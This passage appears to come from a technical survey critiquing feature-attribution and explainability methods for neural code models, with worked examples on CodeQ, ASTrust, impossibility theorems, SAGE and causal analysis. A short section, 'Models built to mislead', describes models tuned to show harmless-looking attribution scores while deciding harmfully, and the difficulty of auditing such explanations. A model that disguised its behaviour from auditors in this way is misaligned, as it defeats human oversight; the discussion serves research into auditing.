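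$$r^{(k+1)} = r^{(k)} \cup \Big\{\arg\max_{j \notin r^{(k)}} P\big(w_t \mid w_{r^{(k)} \cup \{j\}}\big)\Big\}$$

Here $w_t$ is the token to explain and $r^{(k)}$ is the set of earlier tokens chosen after $k$ steps. The search is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a token it has added, so it may miss a smaller set. Finding $t$ tokens in a context of $p$ tokens takes about $t \times p$ model runs. Khati and colleagues chose the method partly because KernelSHAP would need about 3,048 runs for 500 tokens, but by their formula, the greedy search would need about 3,500 runs to find a seven-token rationale in a context of that length.

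CodeQ then maps each token to a category, using Tree-sitter for code and part-of-speech labels for words. A table for each program records how strongly tokens of one category helped predict tokens of another. The last step, reduction, combines these tables across programs by taking the mean, the median or another summary statistic. Mapping discards the tokens' positions, so the result can't distinguish a loop keyword on the previous line from one many lines earlier.

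Khati and colleagues applied CodeQ to codeparrot-small, a small Python model. They used four sets of 100 prompts, ranging from a description alone to a description with part of the function, and generated 30 continuations per prompt, or 12,000 in all. They conclude that the model relies on shallow syntax, such as indentation and punctuation, much more often than on conditions or loops. The table gives some of their results for prompts with a function signature and a truncated body. The counts are averages over 30 trials.

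| Category | Tokens in rationales | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 180,000 | 0.063 |
| Expressions | 117,000 | 0.060 |
| Identifiers | 69,300 | 0.065 |
| Structural | 69,100 | 0.064 |
| Punctuation | 36,600 | 0.058 |
| Conditionals | 328 | 0.070 |
| Loops | 261 | 0.092 |
| Exceptions | 43 | 0.187 |

These counts are not corrected for how common each category is in the context. Python code contains far more brackets, commas and names than loop keywords, so a method that picked tokens at random would also pick more brackets, commas and names. Suppose a prompt has 60 punctuation tokens and two loop keywords, and the rationales contain 12 of the punctuation tokens and one of the keywords. Punctuation appears 12 times as often in the rationales, but the method selected half of the loop keywords and only a fifth of the punctuation. Dividing each category's share of the rationales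 by its share of the context would correct for this.

The median probabilities are also evidence against the conclusion, since they are higher for loops and exceptions than for punctuation. Even taken at face value, the counts don't fully support it. Punctuation makes up only about 7% of the programming-language total, and indentation has no row of its own. Errors are the largest category, with about a third of the total. These are presumably the parts that Tree-sitter could not parse, which would be common in prompts that stop partway through a function. If so, the error count reflects the truncated code more than the model's behavior.

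A second experiment shows how much token counts and average influence can differ. Khati and colleagues used BART-large to generate Java tests from a method and its surrounding class. The class's declared fields appeared in the rationales most often, with about 11,000 tokens, but had the lowest average influence, 0.006. The method under test had an average influence of 0.5.

Small counts also make the tables of influence between categories unreliable. The largest value for prompts with truncated code is 0.647, for the influence of exception tokens on punctuation. But a typical trial had only 16 exception tokens across all its rationales, so a few cases could produce that value.

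To justify the grouping, Khati and colleagues report that the entropy of the rationales, a measure of how spread out they are, fell from 18–21 bits for tokens to about 10 bits for categories. They read this as evidence that the categories capture real structure, but merging items into groups can never raise entropy, and random groups would lower it too. The categories should instead be compared with random ones of the same sizes. The 10-bit figure also can't be the entropy of the 30 categories in their table, which is at most $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits. It may refer to pairs of categories.

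They also report that grouping strengthened the signal about sixfold, from a median probability below 0.012 for tokens to between 0.06 and 0.07 for most categories. Pooling alone can't explain this increase. The median of a whole collection always lies between the lowest and highest medians of its parts, and all but one of the 30 categories have a median of at least 0.025, so the two sets of medians must come from different calculations, perhaps with many zeros in one of them.

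Khati and colleagues asked 37 students and researchers which tokens were responsible for some of the models' outputs. The overlap between their choices and the rationales, as a share of all tokens in either, was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation. The low overlap is evidence against the rationales' plausibility to people, but it doesn't measure their faithfulness to the model. The overlap may also be low because the method stops when it has enough tokens, while a person may mark every relevant one.

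### Attention by node type

Attention weights can be grouped in the same way as attribution scores. In *Structural-semantics Guided Program Simplification for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (2023), Shi, Zhu and colleagues did this for SiT, a transformer that generates summaries of functions from their syntax trees. They averaged the weights over all layers and attention heads, added the weights of name fragments back to the node they came from, and summed the weights for each node type. They then divided each type's total by the number of trees that contain that type.

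They give an example of a tree with two method calls, weighted 0.1 and 0.2. Their measure adds the weights, giving the type a score of 0.3, while the mean would be 0.15. They prefer the sum because they think the mean wrongly makes common and important types look unimportant.

For Java, `MemberReference`, which includes uses of variables, ranked first. It scored 0.299 in the encoder (the part of SiT that reads the tree) and 0.211 in the decoder (the part that writes the summary). Types for method calls and declarations also ranked high, while loops and branches ranked low. Results for Python were similar, with `Name` first and `While`, `For` and `Break` near the bottom. Shi and colleagues suggest that SiT may not take control flow into account.

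Summing creates the opposite problem from the one it was meant to avoid, because it favors common node types. The weights in a tree add up to 1, so if SiT gave every node equal attention, a type that made up 30% of the nodes would get 0.30, and a single `for` in a tree of 100 nodes would get 0.01. `MemberReference` is common in Java and loops are rare, so the ranking might mostly reflect frequency. Comparing each type's total with its share of the nodes would show which types get more attention than their frequency alone would explain.

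Shi and colleagues also tested whether the weights can be used to identify dispensable code. Their tool deletes the statements and nodes with the lowest weights, taking neighbouring nodes into account. They then trained three summarization models on the reduced trees. BLEU measures how closely the generated summaries match human-written ones. The table gives the results for Java with the maximum input cut from 256 nodes to 128.

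| Model | BLEU, full trees | BLEU, reduced trees | Change in training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | 45.17 | 45.33 | −23.5% |
| SCRIPT | 46.01 | 46.50 | −33.9% |
| AST-Trans | 46.34 | 45.35 | −30.5% |

This is a useful saving, and it carries over to two models that didn't supply the weights. But the models were trained on the reduced trees, so the test has the same weakness as ROAR, the retraining test for image classifiers. The test also didn't include a comparison with random deletion. SiT did about as well with a quarter of the nodes, which suggests that the trees are highly redundant and that a cruder method might have worked too.

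### Confidence by node type

ASTrust instead groups the probabilities that a language model gives to each token of a program. Palacio, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) developed it from an earlier method in *Towards More Trustworthy and Interpretable LLMs for Code through Syntax-Grounded Explanations*. Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023) had tried the earlier method on 12 models and about 10 million tokens of Python in *Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures*.

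ASTrust matches each token to a leaf of the program's syntax tree and gives every inner node the median probability of the tokens inside it. It then sorts the node types into ten categories, such as Decisions, Iterations and Data Types. For example, the token `if` belongs to an `if` leaf inside an `if_statement` node, and both count towards Decisions. ASTrust draws the tree with a value on each node for a single program, and reports an average per category for a collection of programs.

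These values measure how confident the model is in its output, not how much each part of the input influenced it. A low value for Iterations means that the model often predicts loops with low confidence. It doesn't show whether loops in the input affect the model's other predictions. ASTrust therefore can't replace attribution methods, although its category averages look similar to theirs.

The median can also hide the uncertainty that a developer most needs to see. Suppose a model writes a function name in three tokens, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.99 and 0.98. The low first probability reflects uncertainty about which name to use, and the first token then made the other two easy to predict. The median is 0.98, but the probability of the whole name is the product, about 0.19. *Protocode* (2025) uses the mean for the same purpose, which would give 0.72. Nesting has a similar effect. If a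 model gave a low probability to `if` but high probabilities to the 20 tokens inside the statement, the median for `if_statement` will be high.

Palacio and colleagues report a causal connection between a model's learning error and its ability to predict different syntax categories. Part of this connection is built into the measures, because both are calculated from token probabilities. The earlier study measured error as cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probabilities given to the correct tokens. A model that predicts names badly will have a higher loss because names make up many of the tokens in that average.

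## Why explanations of single programs may not describe the whole model

An average attribution score for loops summarises many local explanations. A researcher who treats this average as a fact about the model has to assume that the explanations together determine how the model behaves. This assumption can fail even when every score is exact and no one has cherry-picked the programs.

### Two classifiers with the same scores

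Suppose one classifier recognises digit-reversing programs only if they contain both `for` and `%`, so its output is $x_1x_2$. Another needs just one of the two tokens, so its output is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. For a program with both tokens, integrated gradients gives each token 0.5 in the "either" classifier, as calculated earlier. In the "both" classifier, the derivative for each token is the other token's value, which rises from 0 to 1 along the path and averages 0.5, so the two classifiers get identical explanations.

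Shapley values also fail to distinguish the two classifiers on this program. For the "both" classifier, the token added second gets all the credit, and for the "either" classifier, the token added first does. Each token is added first in one of the two orders and second in the other, so its average credit is 0.5 under each classifier.

| Program contains | Method | "Both" classifier | "Either" classifier |
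|---|---|---|---|
| `for` and `%` | Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| `for` and `%` | Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| `for` and `%` | Removing one token | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Only `for` | All three methods | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Removing one token does separate them, but occlusion can miss other differences. A model that ignores the program and always outputs 1 would also get (0, 0).

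Averaging scores over programs helps distinguish the two classifiers only if some programs contain one token without the other. If a share $q$ of the programs contains only `for` and the rest contain both tokens, the average score of `for` is $0.5 - 0.5q$ in the "both" classifier and $0.5 + 0.5q$ in the "either" classifier. With $q$ at 1%, the averages are 0.495 and 0.505, close enough for numerical error to hide the difference. On programs with both tokens, a right-hand sum with 100 steps overestimates the "both" classifier's score by 0.005 and underestimates the "either" classifier's by the same amount, which moves the averages to 0.49995 and 0.50005. The difference is still clear in the rare programs, where `for` scores 0 in the "both" classifier and 1 in the "either" classifier, but only if they are examined separately.

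If the tokens always occur together, the training data can't determine which rule a network learns. Two copies of the same network, trained from different random starting points, might be equally accurate while one relies mainly on `for` and the other on `%`. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no ranking of features can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Faithful rankings of the two copies must differ, but a stable ranking must be the same for both, so the two tokens have to be left unranked. A token ranking therefore describes only one trained network, and comparing architectures by their rankings requires several trained copies of each.

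### The impossibility theorems

The two classifiers illustrate a more general problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that complete and linear attribution methods, which include integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. The theorems assume that inputs can vary continuously and that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

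A model with a single input shows why completeness isn't enough. The functions $F(x) = x$ and $G(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at $x = 1$, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1 in both cases. But a small increase beyond $x = 1$ raises $F$ and lowers $G$, which peaks at $x = 0.75$. The same argument applies, by linearity, to models that add up many such functions, one for each input.

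Suppose someone sees only the scores (0.5, 0.5) and has to decide whether a program would keep its classification without `for`. Whatever rule they follow, they answer "yes" with some probability $p$, so they are right about the "either" classifier with probability $p$ and about the "both" classifier with probability $1 - p$. The rule is no better than random guessing in the sense that these two probabilities add up to 1, just as they would for someone who ignored the scores and tossed a coin, fair or biased. In the general version, the sum of a rule's worst-case accuracy on models for which the answer is yes and its worst-case accuracy on models for which the answer is no can't be more than 1.

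The theorems therefore limit what scores can guarantee. They don't imply that the scores are random, or that a rule based on them must fail on most trained networks. A developer who knew that nearly all code classifiers were of the "either" type could almost always be right by answering "yes" every time, without using the scores.

The preprint, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), applies the results to practical tasks, including recourse (finding how to change an input to get a better outcome, as a rejected loan applicant might) and detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature. Once the task is clear, changing the feature and running the model again can work better than many attribution methods, because it measures the feature's effect directly.

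The result doesn't apply to some models and questions. In a linear model, dividing a feature's score by its distance from the baseline gives its weight, which determines the effect of any change to that feature. The plain gradient is reliable for infinitesimally small changes, but this is little help with code, where even the smallest edit replaces one token with another. The theorems don't cover occlusion, or integrated gradients on Nguyen's mixture-of-experts model, because neither is complete.

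The theorems assume continuous inputs. Programs are discrete, but a code model's embeddings are continuous, so the theorems apply to small changes in the embeddings. No programmer can make such changes, but the problem doesn't depend on continuity, because the "both" and "either" classifiers already differ on ordinary programs with whole tokens.

The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the question of which of two differing explanations is correct as usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That seems right if nobody has specified the explanation's purpose. But each classifier either keeps or changes its classification of a program when `for` is removed, and running the model once more shows which.

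### What the user already knows about the model

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start from the set of all models a user considers possible. A prediction rules out the models that would have given a different output, and an explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if it narrows the range of outputs that the remaining models could produce on a random sample of other inputs.

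For example, suppose a developer knows that a classifier adds up contributions from `for` and `%`. Scores of (0.5, 0.5) for a program with both tokens then determine the two weights, and the program's output determines the remaining constant, so the developer can calculate the output for every other combination of the tokens. But if the tokens might interact, the same scores are consistent with either the "both" classifier or the "either" classifier.

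Günther and colleagues found the same pattern for several kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with bounded gradients that change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Some input with a different classification | All continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |

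An input that the model classifies differently from the original is informative even for a complex model if it is guaranteed to be the nearest such input, because every closer input must then have the original classification. Practical search programs do not guarantee that the input they find is the nearest.

More explanations don't solve the problem. Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results in the table hold for any finite number of explanations, and so also for averages over them. A similar construction works for integrated gradients. Given any two smooth models, one can build a third that matches the first inside a thin tube around the path from the baseline to each explained program, and matches the second everywhere else. The third model has the same attribution scores as the first on all the explained programs but behaves like the second on practically all other inputs.

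Training is unlikely to produce such a hybrid. Günther and colleagues' definition is also strict, because a model stays on the list until the explanations rule it out with certainty. They leave a version based on high probability to future work, and their framework covers tabular data, not text or language models. How well explanations of single programs describe a whole code model therefore depends largely on how smoothly the model behaves. The vulnerability detector changed its verdict when `b < a` became `b`, although the bug remained, which suggests that real code models may not behave smoothly.

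### Which programs get explained

Published explanations usually cover a few selected programs. Han and colleagues chose three programs per task and showed one in the main article. For the classification averages, they picked one class "for clear visualization". Selected examples are a reasonable way to introduce a method, but they can't show how often the model behaves the same way on other programs.

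Even a random sample can easily miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $p$ of programs, a random sample of $n$ programs will miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$.

| Programs examined | Chance of missing a behaviour found in 1% | Chance of missing one found in 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 73% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.003% |
| 300 | 5% | Practically 0 |

One percent of POJ-104 is 520 programs. A researcher who explains 100 programs chosen at random from the collection has more than a one in three chance of missing all 520. Seeing one may not be enough either, because a single odd explanation is easy to dismiss as noise.

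Choosing examples for clarity makes the problem worse. Suppose the scores are unrelated to what the model uses, but 10% of the explanations look sensible by chance. An author who looks through 20 of them has an 88% chance of finding at least one that looks sensible.

Explaining only correct predictions especially hides shortcuts. Suppose a detector uses a sound rule on 70% of programs, with 95% accuracy, and a shortcut on the other 30%, with 60% accuracy. The shortcut then accounts for 21% of its correct predictions and 77% of its mistakes. Gupta and colleagues explained only failures that their network had correctly predicted, which was reasonable because they wanted to find bugs. The programs they excluded would probably have revealed more about the network itself.

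The choice of dataset can mislead in the same way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to interpret individual neurons in the language model BERT by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most. Neuron 221 seemed to respond to the meaning of song titles on questions from the website Quora, to historical events or opening dates on Wikipedia passages, and to something else on novels. Across four datasets, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

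Bolukbasi and colleagues also had annotators look for patterns in sets of sentences that scored highest along random directions in BERT's embedding space. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of these sets, compared with 80% for real neurons and 14% for randomly drawn sentences. A convincing pattern therefore wasn't evidence that a neuron had a special role. They attribute the patterns along random directions partly to BERT grouping similar sentences together, so that the highest-scoring sentences from one dataset tend to resemble each other. The study concerns neurons rather than attribution scores, but anyone who looks for a theme in the highest-scoring programs of a single dataset runs the same risk.

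### Opposite behaviour behind one average

Suppose a detector flags C functions that contain exactly one of the tokens `lock` and `unlock`, a sensible sign that a programmer forgot to release a lock. Its output is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 if `lock` and `unlock`, respectively, are present and 0 otherwise. In a function with only `lock`, removing that token lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its occlusion score is +1. In a function with both tokens, removing `lock` raises the output from 0 to 1, so its score is −1. Integrated gradients, with a baseline that contains neither token, gives `lock` a score of 1 in the first function and 0 in the second.

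The averages over functions that contain `lock` depend on how many of them also contain `unlock`.

| Share that also contains `unlock` | Average occlusion score of `lock` | Average integrated gradients score of `lock` |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | −0.8 | 0.1 |

The detector is the same in every row. A researcher with the first dataset would conclude that `lock` makes a function look suspicious, and one who used occlusion on the third would conclude that it makes a function look safe. Averaging the absolute values of the occlusion scores prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling within a node type, and gives 1 in every row. This shows that the token matters, but not that its effect reverses when `unlock` is present.

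Even averages of absolute SHAP scores can hide a feature completely. Scientists often compute these averages over a dataset and discard the features with the lowest ones. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a counterexample in which the data points form a ring. One feature has a SHAP score of exactly 0 at every point on the ring, although the model's output clearly depends on it. The usual version of SHAP replaces removed features with values from other data points, which creates points off the ring. The model in the example is constructed so that its outputs at those points cancel the feature's scores.

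Their remedy is to shuffle each feature's values independently across the dataset before computing the scores. They prove that a low average score on the shuffled data does justify discarding the feature. Shuffling is easy with a table of measurements, but with source code it would mix tokens from different programs, and few of the results would parse.

Integrated gradients has a similar blind spot, which involves partly present tokens. Consider the function

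$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2 - x_1x_2^3$$

where $x_1$ stands for `for` and $x_2$ for `%`. A program with only `%` gets an output of 1, and adding `for` halves it. But integrated gradients divides each product in proportion to its exponents, so `for` gets $\tfrac{1}{4}$ from the second term and $-\tfrac{1}{4}$ from the third. Its score is 0 in every possible program, and so is any average of its scores. The Shapley value for a program with both tokens is −0.25, because it uses only whole tokens. The function is contrived, but it shows that a zero average over a complete dataset doesn't prove that a model ignores a token.

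### Whether global explanations are harder to compute

Some kinds of explanation are easier to compute for the whole model than for a single prediction, although researchers often explain single predictions because a global explanation seems out of reach. A sufficient reason is a set of features that determines a prediction, whatever values the other features take. When a program contains both tokens, `for` alone is a sufficient reason for the "either" classifier's prediction, and so is `%` alone. A global sufficient reason must determine the prediction for every input, so for this classifier it must include both tokens.

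Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that a model has only one global sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped, whereas a single prediction can have exponentially many local ones. Suppose a classifier accepts any program with at least 10 of 20 characteristic tokens. If a program contains all 20, any 10 of them are a sufficient reason, which gives 184,756 equally short explanations, while the only global one is the full set of 20.

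The table shows how hard it is to find such explanations in the worst case. A feature is necessary if every sufficient reason contains it, and redundant if every sufficient reason stays sufficient without it.

| Task | Neural network, one input | Neural network, all inputs | Linear model, one input | Linear model, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
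| Check whether a feature is redundant | $\Pi_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Check whether a feature is necessary | Polynomial | coNP-complete | Polynomial | Polynomial |

"Polynomial" means the computing time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. Nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every case of a coNP-complete problem, and computer scientists believe $\Sigma_2^P$- and $\Pi_2^P$-complete problems are harder still. For neural networks, the global version is therefore easier in the first two rows and harder in the third. In practice, a search may be much faster than the worst case, as Wang and colleagues found when searching for the wheat in each program.

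Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, relaxed the definition so that the chosen features only have to preserve the prediction with a given probability. For a fixed dataset, an algorithm can find a global set with no superfluous features in polynomial time, even for a neural network, while the local version is NP-hard. The difference arises because adding a feature to the set can lower this probability for a single program but never lowers the average over all programs. An algorithm can therefore find a global set by starting with all the features and discarding them one by one. For example, suppose the four combinations of `for` and `%` are equally common. The "either" classifier accepts 75% of all programs, including those with only `for`. It accepts only 50% of programs without `%`, so for a program with only `for`, fixing the absence of `%` lowers the probability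 of the same prediction from 75% to 50%. Averaged over all programs, fixing whether `%` is present raises that probability from 62.5% to 75%.

For code, this guarantee could easily be trivial. If the features are the tokens at each position, hardly any two programs in a dataset will have the same tokens at more than a few positions. Each program can then be compared only with itself, so the set counts as sufficient whatever the model does. Coarser features, such as which node types a program contains, would reduce this problem.

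*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) studies a different task, approximating a complex model with a simpler one, and supports the more familiar view that global explanations are harder than local ones. At a given level of complexity, a local approximation has an average error no greater than that of a global one, and a global approximation may need complexity that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Whether local or global explanations are harder therefore depends on the kind of explanation. None of these results is about attribution scores, but they weaken the argument that global explanations always take too much computation to attempt.

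### Models built to mislead

The problems so far can arise even when everyone is honest, but some providers may also have a reason to hide what a model does. Many attribution methods run the model on artificial inputs, such as programs with half their tokens masked. A model can behave differently on these inputs than on real programs, so its scores may look harmless even though its decisions are harmful. Günther and colleagues list several earlier studies in which researchers manipulated explanations. A provider who computes the scores can also make them up.

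*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines whether outsiders can detect false explanations by collecting many predictions and their explanations and checking them for contradictions. The paper finds that this can take an impractical number of queries, particularly when inputs have many features. The number depends on how large a region each explanation covers. If an explanation applies only to programs almost identical to the one explained, two explanations will rarely apply to the same program, so they can rarely contradict each other.

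### Questions about a single program

A local explanation can still be correct for the program it explains. In the "both" classifier and the "either" classifier, 0.5 is the correct share of the output change to assign to `for`. The mistake is to treat that score as a prediction about other programs. Günther and colleagues themselves reject the conclusion that local explanations are useless, and name exploratory data analysis and debugging as areas where an occasional misleading explanation may do little harm.

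Many practical questions concern one program, such as which line of a failing exercise a student should look at first. In Gupta and colleagues' test, the line that integrated gradients ranked highest was buggy in 20% of programs, compared with about 6% for a random line. The student can check the suggestion at once and loses little if it is wrong, whatever the network does with other students' programs.

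Other questions seem local but depend on how the model's output would change if the code were edited. A developer who asks why a detector flagged a function often wants to know which edit would stop it from being flagged. The impossibility theorems apply to these questions, so a high attribution score is at best a suggestion for what to edit first. The developer can run the detector on the edited function to see whether it gets flagged again, but still has to check that the edit removed the vulnerability.

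A single program can also disprove a general claim. A company might state that its vulnerability detector never relies on function names. If renaming one function changes the verdict without changing the program's behaviour, that claim is false. An attribution score may have led someone to try that function, but the proof comes from renaming it. One renaming doesn't show whether names change the verdict for one function in ten or one in ten thousand.

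## Ways to move from single programs to claims about the model

### Choosing examples that cover more

People can read only a few explanations, so it matters which programs they see. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, also describes a way to choose them called submodular pick. It explains every program in a collection and puts the scores in a table $W$, with a row for each program $i$ and a column for each feature $j$. The importance of a feature is

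$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

Submodular pick first selects the program whose scored features have the highest total importance. It then repeatedly selects the program that adds the most importance from features not yet covered, until it reaches the number of explanations the user is willing to read. Finding the best selection is NP-hard, but this greedy search always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. In the example below, every nonzero score is 1.

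| Program | Features with nonzero scores | Value as first pick | Value as second pick, after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `for`, `%` | 3.15 | – |
| B | `for`, `%` | 3.15 | 0 |
| C | `for` | 1.73 | 0 |
| D | `while` | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Program D comes second although its only feature is rare, because B and C would show the reader nothing new.

The paper tested the method on two classifiers that sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The first was 94.0% accurate on test posts but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about religion, partly because it used words from message headers, such as "Posting". The second, trained without many of those words, was 88.6% accurate on the test posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so choosing by test accuracy alone would have selected the worse classifier. Participants compared explanations from both classifiers for six posts. Most identified the better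 classifier, and more did so when submodular pick chose the posts than when the posts were random.

However, coverage ignores the sign of a score. For the detector that flags functions containing exactly one of `lock` and `unlock`, each token has a negative occlusion score in a function that contains both. If these tokens are the only features, that function covers both, and functions with only `lock`, where its score is positive, add no coverage. The reader would see `lock` only where it makes a function look safe to the detector. The selected programs also aren't a random sample.

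### Clustering explanations

Spectral relevance analysis sorts explanations into groups instead of averaging them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, developed it for image classifiers. It has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for each image with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size.
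3. Link similar heatmaps and use spectral clustering to find groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues of the matrix that describes the links, which indicates how many groups are clearly separate, and inspect each group.

The analysis found that a classifier trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs used four strategies to recognise horses. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two relied on a source tag in the corner of the picture, one for portrait and one for landscape format. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse", which confirmed that the classifier used it. That classifier wasn't a neural network, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied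 the method to a deep neural network trained to recognise the same kinds of object. From the clusters, they found that the network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges of the picture, a strategy they had missed when inspecting heatmaps by eye.

Small groups are harder to find. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used the method to label groups of images and found that it struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. A likely reason is the way it links heatmaps. Suppose 10 of 1,000 heatmaps involve a shortcut, and the method links each to its 20 nearest neighbours. Each of the 10 has only nine others like it, so at least 11 of its links must lead outside the group.

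Applications of spectral relevance analysis to source code are hard to find, and there may be none. Step 2 is an obvious obstacle because positions in programs do not correspond as they do in pictures. The fortieth token may be `while` in one program and a bracket in the next. Using one score per node type would give every program a list of the same length. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a clustering method that would suit such lists, because it compares the rankings of features and represents each cluster by a real explanation. But scoring by node type would merge `strcpy` with every other identifier, which would hide a detector's reliance on that name. The clusters might also reflect differences between the programs, such as length. Clustering the programs by node counts alone would help to check this.

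### Measuring importance with SAGE

SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, measures how much each feature improves a model's predictions over a whole dataset. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the value of a set of features $S$ as

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big]$$

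Here $Y$ is the correct answer and the loss $\ell$ measures the error. $f_S(X_S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known, and $f_\varnothing$ is its average output when none are. The SAGE values are the Shapley values of $v$, so they add up to the total reduction in error.

SAGE is still an average of local scores, but these scores explain the model's error on each example instead of its output. Suppose a detector outputs 1 for functions whose names have a certain prefix and 0 for the rest, and half of all functions have the prefix. With squared error as the loss, the two kinds of average differ as follows.

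| Dataset | Average absolute Shapley value of the output | SAGE value |
|---|---|---|
| All functions with the prefix are vulnerable, and no others | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Half of the functions are vulnerable, regardless of prefix | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The detector uses the prefix in the same way in both rows. SAGE shows that this shortcut is harmful on the second dataset but makes it look useful on the first. A researcher looking for shortcuts therefore needs data from projects where the shortcut doesn't work.

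Covert and colleagues calculated SAGE values directly, with 100 to 10,000 times fewer model runs than explaining each example and averaging the results. They also trained new models on several thousand subsets of features and checked whether the total importance of each subset predicted the performance of the model trained on it. The correlation was 0.9937 on bank marketing data and 0.4868 on handwritten digits. SAGE was barely better than permutation tests, which shuffle one feature at a time and measure the increase in error. Their correlations were 0.9918 and 0.4855. A simpler method did slightly better than SAGE on two of the five datasets. None of the datasets contained code.

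*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that SAGE can credit a feature the model doesn't use if it is correlated with one the model does use. If a detector looks only for `malloc`, then `free` may also get credit, because functions that contain one often contain the other. In practice, Covert and colleagues fill in missing features independently of the known ones, which ties the scores more closely to what the model computes but creates unrealistic inputs. Even without correlation, SAGE doesn't show how features work together. If all four combinations of `for` and `%` are equally common, and the "both" and "either" classifiers each do their own task perfectly, both tokens have the same SAGE value, about 0.094, in each classifier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that a Shapley score isn't in itself a reason to keep or discard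 a feature.

### Estimating causes with do_code

A model may predict buggy code badly because of the bugs, or because buggy methods tend to be longer. do_code, a method from Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*, tries to separate these explanations. The user first draws a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects:

```
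code metrics Z  ->  treatment T   (buggy or fixed code)
code metrics Z  ->  outcome Y     (the model's error)
treatment T     ->  outcome Y
```

The metrics, such as length, complexity and number of loops, are possible confounders because they may affect both the treatment and the outcome. Setting the treatment by intervention removes the first arrow. The adjustment formula estimates the result from existing data:

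$$p(Y \mid do(T = t)) = \sum_z p(Y \mid t, z)\,p(z)$$

An ordinary comparison would weight each group by $p(z \mid t)$ instead of $p(z)$. Suppose the model's loss is 4 for long methods and 2 for short ones, whether or not they have bugs. If 80% of buggy methods and 20% of fixed methods are long, the average losses are 3.6 and 2.4. Using the same length weights in both averages reduces the difference to 0.

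The average treatment effect is the difference in outcome between the two treatments after this adjustment. do_code then tests the estimate. For example, replacing the treatment with random values should reduce the effect to about zero, while removing a random part of the data should hardly change it.

Palacio and colleagues ran seven case studies on recurrent networks, GPT-2-style transformers and a version of CodeBERT. Type II clones differ only in names, constants, types, layout and comments, while Type III clones also have changed, added or missing statements.

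| Treatment | Estimated effect | Their conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instead of buggy code | Loss: −0.0003 to −0.00002 | No causal effect |
| Removing comments | Loss: 0.00003 to 0.0026 | Estimate not robust |
| Edit distance, Type II clones | Difference in loss: 0.56 to 0.87 | Causal effect |
| Edit distance, Type III clones | Difference in loss: −0.27 to 0.11 | Inconsistent |
| Number of layers | Loss: −0.012 to −0.006 | Confounding |
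| Number of units per layer | Token probabilities: practically 0 | No causal effect |
| Masking one node type instead of random tokens | Similarity of syntax trees: 0.03 to 0.17 (absolute value) | Random masking does more damage |

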